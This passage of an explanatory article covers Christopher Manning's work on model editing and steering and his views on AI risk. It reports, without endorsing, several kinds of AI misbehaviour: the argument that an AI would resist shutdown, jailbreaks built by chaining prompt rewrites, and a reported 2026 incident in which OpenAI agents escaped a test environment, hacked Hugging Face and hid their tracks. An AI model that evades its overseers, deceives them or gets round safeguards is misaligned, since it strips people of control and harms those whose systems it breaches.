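Their method, MEND, starts from the gradient, the list of changes that ordinary fine-tuning would make to the weights. A second, much smaller network learns to turn this gradient into a better-targeted change. This is difficult because the gradient is so large. A layer that takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights (4,096 × 4,096), and its gradient has just as many entries. Even a very simple editing network that took all of them as input would need about 137 billion weights for that one layer.

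The gradient has a structure that avoids this. For a single token, it is the product of two vectors:

gradient = δ uᵀ

The vector u is the layer's input, and δ measures how the error would change with each of the layer's outputs. The gradient's entry in row i and column j is δᵢ × uⱼ. If u is (1, 2) and δ is (3, −1), the gradient's rows are (3, 6) and (−1, −2). The two vectors determine the whole gradient, so the editing network reads only 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers. It produces two new vectors of the same lengths. MEND multiplies their product by a learned step size and subtracts the result from the layer's weights. For a correction of several tokens, MEND treats each token's pair of vectors separately and adds up the results.

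The editing network learns from many practice corrections. After each one, its loss has two parts:

loss = c × [−log p(new answer | reworded question)] + KL(old model, edited model)

The first part is small when the edited model gives the new answer to a reworded question. The second part penalises side effects by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for an unrelated input. The constant c sets the balance between them. Mitchell and colleagues could train the editor in less than a day on one graphics processor, even for a model with over ten billion weights, and each later edit took a single step.

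In their tests, MEND succeeded on 88% of edits to GPT-J, compared with 80% for fine-tuning, and did less damage to the model's other predictions. On T5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights, MEND succeeded on 89% of edits, fine-tuning on 87%, and an earlier learned editor on 4%. The fine-tuning result makes the abstract's claim that only MEND could effectively edit models of that size look too strong. On a small model, MEND's success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 made together.

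MEND failed at larger scales. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced a rival method called MEMIT, reported that MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME, another method, took over 12 hours. But after MEND's edits, GPT-J gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one only about 16% of the time, barely more than the 15% for the unedited model. After MEMIT's edits, it did so 99% of the time.

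*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), by the team that had created MEND, introduced SERAC, which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and keeps corrections in a separate list. When a question arrives, a classifier estimates whether any stored correction applies to it. If one does, a second, smaller model answers using both the question and the correction. Otherwise, the original model answers as usual.

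Storing the corrections separately makes them easy to inspect and delete, and keeps them from damaging unrelated knowledge in the weights. On a harder set of questions, including some whose answers followed from the correction, SERAC succeeded about 91% of the time and MEND about 48%. But if SERAC's classifier misses a relevant question, the original model gives the old answer, because SERAC does not remove the old fact.

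### Do corrections spread?

*MQuAKE* (2023), by Zexuan Zhong, Zhengxuan Wu, Manning, Christopher Potts and Danqi Chen, tested whether editing one fact in a language model also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. The test questions required chains of two to four facts, at least one of which the researchers had edited.

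Before editing, GPT-J answered 43% of these questions correctly according to the old facts. After MEMIT's edits, it recalled 97% of the new facts when asked directly but answered only 8% of the chained questions correctly. With MEND, it recalled 73% of the new facts and answered 9% of the chained questions correctly. Prompting the model to reason step by step helped, but the best score was only 18%.

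This is a serious failure by Manning's account of meaning, because the edits changed one connection but not the ones around it. The editing methods may be more at fault than the models, since GPT-J could combine facts far more often before it was edited.

Zhong and colleagues' alternative, MeLLo, again stores the new facts as text. It has the model split a question into steps, answer each one provisionally and check that answer against the stored facts. With the edits from 3,000 test cases stored, MeLLo answered 41% of the chained questions using a version of GPT-3, but only about 10% using GPT-J. The method needs a model that can already follow a multi-step procedure.

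The exact scores should be treated with some caution. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (2024), by other researchers, found that clerical and procedural errors had corrupted many of the benchmark's questions and answers, up to 76% depending on the setting. One cause was that edits from different test cases could contradict each other when stored together. This matters more for the MeLLo figures than for tests of one case at a time.

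Later work has been even more critical of model editing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) showed that the usual tests were too easy. They gave the model the correct earlier words while scoring an answer, so an early mistake could not spoil the rest. When the model had to write its whole answer unaided, average success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. Researchers still use MEND as a point of comparison. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to systems that interpret medical images, where a correction that disturbs other answers could be dangerous. For most everyday updates, though, putting current documents in the prompt is simpler.

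### Steering against prompting

Steering changes a model's general behaviour rather than a fact, usually by adding a vector to its internal state as it generates text. For example, adding a vector associated with baseball should make the model mention baseball. Many researchers hoped to find such vectors with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into thousands of components, each ideally representing one recognisable concept.

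*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, including Manning, compared these methods with simply asking the model. The researchers tried to make two of Google's Gemma models work a given concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The combined score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them scored zero overall.

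Prompting averaged 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the team's own method, the best of those that added a single vector, and 0.17 for sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders also did poorly at detecting whether a concept was present in a text. A much simpler technique, which subtracts the average internal vector for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, did better.

The autoencoders performed poorly partly because of the components chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that some components respond to a concept in the input while others affect the output. Discarding components with little effect on the output made steering two to three times better, which brought autoencoders close to methods that learn from labelled examples.

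Prompting has its own weakness, because users can often persuade a model to ignore its instructions. Wu, Manning and colleagues addressed this in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025). They trained steering vectors on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, an approach related to DPO, and substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. When used to keep a concept out of the model's answers, their vectors withstood adversarial prompts that defeated a written instruction.

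## How does Manning judge the risks of AI?

Manning thinks AI could do serious harm, especially by destroying jobs and concentrating wealth, and that engineering and law can limit that harm. He gives much less weight to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

Manning mainly doubts that AI systems able to outperform people at most tasks will arrive soon, and that people would fail to control them. Companies are trying to build such systems, and the usual argument for existential risk is that nobody can guarantee they will pursue the goals their makers intended. A system with different goals would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. If it were also more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to correct the mistake. Another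 argument concerns misuse, such as a group using AI to design a pandemic virus.

### Early 2023: laws, but no slowdown

When Weil interviewed him in late February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Manning opposed slowing the development of language technology and doubted that anyone could. He said that if responsible developers held back, others who felt "less morally bound" would do the work worse.

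He contrasted AI with nuclear technology, which governments can contain because few people have the knowledge and the facilities are large. Someone who wanted to produce disinformation could do something useful with eight gaming graphics processors, which cost about $1,000 each, and a $4,000 computer to run them. A few friends with similar equipment could do more.

The example shows why governments cannot stop people from running small models, but few organisations can train the strongest ones. According to Manning's slides from February 2025, Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model for about two months on 16,000 specialist processors, at a cost of roughly $25 million. A government could find the organisations able to do that, so the nuclear comparison fits the strongest models better than he allowed. But Meta then released the model's weights, and nobody can recall weights that thousands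 of people have downloaded. Controls on a dangerous model would therefore have to apply before its release.

They would also have to work across borders. In the same slides, Manning estimated that American companies were at most six months ahead of their rivals, and concluded that US policy alone could not determine how AI develops. He wanted the United States to keep its lead by supporting universities, training engineers and sharing software, rather than by keeping the best models inside a few companies.

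Manning did not trust those companies to police themselves. He told Weil that their talk of responsibility was a political position, meant to persuade governments that laws were unnecessary. He favoured laws as the only effective way to constrain people's behaviour, but saw almost no chance of sensible American regulation soon, and thought China was doing more. Laws would also partly overcome his own objection to holding back, because they can bind less scrupulous developers too, at least within one country.

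Weil pointed out that Manning had a financial stake in the technology through AIX Ventures, while Emily Bender, his opponent in the dispute over meaning, had none and could more easily urge delay.

### The "quiet middle"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments. Two months later, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

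Around that time, Manning wrote on Twitter that AI had two loud groups. The "AI Safety" group, he said, built hype by invoking existential risks "to distract from the real harms", while developing AI at full speed. The "AI Ethics" group saw dangers everywhere and claimed it was wisest not to use AI. He accused it of "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds the hype. Most people in AI, he wrote, worked in a "quiet middle". They expected large benefits in areas such as healthcare and education, and believed that careful engineering and regulation could minimise the serious risks, as had happened with electricity, cars and planes.

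The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, cited the post to support his view that AI posed no meaningful risk of extinction. He also cited Bender, who called warnings of doom a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Manning and Bender thus agreed about extinction, although Manning dismissed criticisms of AI like hers as criti-hype.

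Sherjil Ozair, then at DeepMind, replied that a few years earlier people had considered AI regulation a crazy idea. He said the researchers now claiming the respectable middle ground were ridiculing the people who had made it respectable. His complaint about credit is fair, but it does not show that their position is wrong.

Who signed the 2023 statement is a bigger problem for Manning's account. Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, counted more than 250 university professors among the signatories when he answered other critics who had called the statement a distraction. The professors had no products to promote or business models to protect. Manning's accusation fits the heads of the companies better, because they signed and went on building AI. Even they could use the argument Manning had given Weil, that if they stopped, someone less careful would take their place. Manning also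 has investments of his own, and neither side's motives can settle whether the danger is real.

His comparison with cars and planes is a more substantial argument. Engineers made both much safer, largely by studying crashes and then changing designs and rules. That method works when society can survive each accident. People who worry about extinction think the worst AI accident would leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Unlike a car, an AI system might also try to get around its safety controls. The comparison therefore works well for biased hiring software or bad medical advice, but applying it to existential risk means assuming that failures will be small enough to learn from, which Manning still needs to show.

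### Power, agents and control

Manning returned to the subject in the last lecture of his spring 2024 course. In the slides (Manning 2024, *NLP, linguistics, and philosophy*), he asked whether everyone will lose their jobs, whether five to ten technology giants will take almost all the money, and whether to fear an imminent "singularity", by which he meant the point at which machines have general intelligence beyond the human level.

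The slides on the singularity include criticism of the extinction argument. Joelle Pineau, then a senior researcher at Meta, objected that treating extinction as infinitely bad makes it impossible to discuss other outcomes rationally. That is a good objection to assuming infinite harm, but the argument also works with finite harm. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the dispute is over whether the probability is anywhere near 1%.

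In his slides, Manning then discussed the harm people might do with AI. He cited research suggesting that people are more likely to believe disinformation written by AI, and a study that found AI propaganda effective even with GPT-3, by then an old model. He expected fake audio and video to be worse. He told students to worry about what powerful people and organisations will use AI to do, and closed with Carl Sagan's warning of a world in which very few people control awesome technologies and the public cannot question them.

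In February 2025 Manning wrote about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. He accepted that accidents and malicious use both become more likely as agents gain connections and autonomy. But he argued that humanity has ample experience controlling things far more powerful than any single person, such as corporations and nation states. He wrote that the "real risks to humanity" were ones such as climate change and pandemics, and that AI would probably help to solve them.

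Corporations are a useful comparison because they too can pursue goals that harm the public, and societies have developed audits, courts and competition law to restrain them. But those controls rely on companies being made up of people. A court can jail a director, an employee can report a crime, and a company cannot copy its staff overnight. Nation states have been much harder to restrain, as two world wars show. Pandemics are also not a separate problem from AI if AI can help someone start one.

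### The narrow path

At a workshop in Singapore on 23 April 2025, Manning gave a talk titled "Large Model Safety: The Narrow Path between Cavalier Building and Paralyzing Fear" (Stanford Linguistics, *Manning in Singapore*, 2025). According to an attendee's published notes, which may not preserve his exact wording, his example of cavalier building was the US vice-president, JD Vance, who had told a summit in Paris that the government would not hinder AI innovation. For paralysing fear, Manning chose *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humanity could lose control of AI by the end of 2027 and a bioweapon eventually wipes people out.

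Manning divided the risks into those that safety measures on the models can reduce, those that threaten the stability of society, and "science fiction" or existential risks.

The first group includes harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse them, but users can get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Developers can block the attacks in published test collections, but a program can generate new ones by chaining together changes to a prompt, such as rewording it and then encoding the letters. Applying 20 possible changes in chains of five gives 3.2 million combinations. Manning concluded that language models might never be fully safe in this sense, and that it did not matter so long as ordinary users rarely saw harmful material. He thought most of the control belongs after the model has produced its answer.

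That standard is reasonable for insults or crude stories but much too weak for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, because one determined user is enough. Preventing such an attack would then depend almost entirely on downstream controls, such as laboratories refusing suspicious orders for DNA.

The first group also includes false statements that models make with confidence. Manning mentioned the finding that people prefer answers that agree with them, and his own group's use of DPO to reduce errors. He also cited *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools by Varun Magesh and colleagues, including Manning himself. These tools search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from the documents they find. Some vendors had promised that this would eliminate hallucinations (invented or false statements).

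Magesh, Manning and their colleagues registered their questions and methods in advance, then asked three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law or the facts wrong, or if it cited a source that did not support what it said. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, working without a legal database, did worse. Some questions deliberately contained false premises, so the rates may be higher than in everyday work, and the results apply only to the products of 2024. Even so, a lawyer using one of these tools would have had to check every citation, which would have reduced the time saved.

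### Jobs and wealth

Manning thought that the second group, the risks to social stability, deserved much more attention than it got. Models were improving quickly while the cost of running them fell. As AI gets cheaper, more employers use it, and the workers it displaces need time to find other jobs. The owners of capital can earn more, because they no longer pay wages for work that their machines now do.

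He linked this to a formula from the French economist Thomas Piketty:

r > g

Here r is the rate of return on capital and g is the growth rate of the economy. If wealth earns 5% a year and its owners reinvest everything, it grows 4.3-fold in 30 years. An economy growing at 2% a year grows 1.8-fold in that time, so the wealth becomes about 2.4 times as large relative to the economy. In practice, owners spend part of their returns, governments tax those returns, and AI could also raise g. The formula therefore describes a pressure towards inequality, which policy can offset. Manning feared that the short-term result would be social dislocation, populist uprisings and violence.

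Manning seems to have become more worried about job loss and unrest over time. In February 2025 he wrote in his slides that AI might cause large-scale job loss, but that this was hard to predict and people had been making the same claim for hundreds of years. The 2024 lecture included one example, a 1961 warning in *Time* magazine that new industries had few jobs for the unskilled. By April 2025 he was saying that the field should be very concerned about unrest. Earlier warnings failed, which is a reason to be cautious about new ones, but AI can affect office work and skilled professions that previous automation largely did not affect.

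When asked in Singapore why AI was taking over people's jobs rather than their chores, Manning said it still struggled with general physical tasks. For example, a system that can draft a contract may not be able to empty a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### His forecasts

On existential risk, Manning argued that predictions such as *AI 2027* echo old science-fiction plots. He expected no singularity in this decade or the next, and perhaps none ever. If one did come, he thought it would happen gradually over decades. The resemblance to fiction is weak evidence either way, since novelists also imagined submarines and Moon landings, so his view of the timing needs separate support.

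Manning thought the claim that AI would replace most programmers was only partly valid. Amazon had used AI to upgrade old Java code, and junior developers had become 26% faster, but he saw only marginal gains for senior ones. Those results came from tools available by early 2025, so they are a weak basis for predicting the effects of later tools.

He also thought that Yann LeCun underestimated language models, while technology executives such as Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg overestimated progress by treating scores on standard tests as effects in the world. The difference between scores and effects is a good reason to expect AI to change workplaces more slowly than test scores rise. It is a weaker reason to expect a distant singularity, because AI that improves AI could speed up progress inside a few laboratories before most employers had adopted it.

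The breakthroughs Manning thought AI still needed, such as better planning and memory for events, give some support for a longer wait. But a list of missing abilities does not show how long researchers will take to develop them. In the same February 2025 slides, he predicted further big breakthroughs and told his audience that "however big you think AI is going to be, it is likely bigger".

That advice is hard to reconcile with ruling out a singularity until at least 2040. Manning may still prove right, but he sounded too certain. He may have changed his mind since April 2025.

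### Concern at Stanford

Some of Manning's colleagues at Stanford HAI now sound more worried than he did. On 22 September 2026 the institute published *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, an account of a panel with the physicist Surya Ganguli, the computer scientist Diyi Yang and the political scientist Rob Reich. Manning did not take part.

The discussion began with a recent incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents had worked together over an extended period. They appeared to know that people might detect them, and took deceptive measures. Yang said researchers already knew of single models exploiting shortcuts to meet a target, but that the scale and complexity of the coordination were new. Ganguli argued that groups of interacting models can develop behaviour that single models do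 not show, and that the science of such groups has barely begun. Reich was most troubled by what looked like deliberate deception, and saw "genuine cause for concern" because nobody can yet explain the behaviour of the strongest models well.

This fits poorly with Manning's comparison with corporations. Hundreds of agents pursuing a task together are somewhat like an organisation, but nobody can question them under oath or deter them with prison. Still, investigators did reconstruct what had happened, and the agents' break-in was far from a catastrophe. It supports his view that people can learn from accidents, so long as the accidents stay this small.

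The panellists' remedies included independent testing, more openness from companies and public oversight, and were close to what Manning has favoured since 2023. Like him, they saw that competition makes it hard to slow down. They differed from him mainly in treating loss of control as a present research problem.

### South Australia's Royal Commission

On 1 October 2026, South Australia appointed Manning to its Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence. Royal commissions are formal public inquiries, and many investigate past wrongdoing. This one will advise on policy, according to the South Australian Government's *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence*.

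The state's premier, Peter Malinauskas, had announced the inquiry in August after meeting OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple in the United States. He warned that unchecked AI was a "material risk" to society and the future of work, as Xinhua reported in *South Australia announces major inquiry into AI* (2026). The leader of the opposition Liberals suggested the inquiry looked like a headline at taxpayers' expense, according to InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026). The government expects to spend up to $3 million on it.

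The commission's chair is Iain Ross, an economist and former Federal Court judge who ran Australia's workplace tribunal for more than a decade. The third member is Kate Pounder, the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. She has also worked with OpenAI, which recently signed an agreement with the state on AI skills, research and investment.

The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026) lists broad terms of reference, covering productivity, the competitiveness of local industry, jobs, education and regulation for the safe development and use of AI. The commissioners must also consider the effects on public trust and democracy, and favour practical steps for the short to medium term. These terms suit Manning's priorities well because they put work and social stability near the centre. Extinction is not listed, and a state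 government has little power over the foreign companies that build the strongest models.

The inquiry does not cover data centres or other AI infrastructure, according to Information Age, and the government has said it will not delay state AI rules or policies while the commissioners work. The final report is due by 1 July 2027, according to the South Australian Government's *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence*.

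Manning will help recommend how a government should regulate AI and encourage businesses to adopt it while he has a financial interest in AI companies, so it is reasonable to ask whether he has a conflict of interest. Information Age lists his positions at AIX Ventures and Moonlake AI but does not raise this question. If he publicly declared his interests, and a rule set out when he should step aside, South Australians could judge his advice for themselves.
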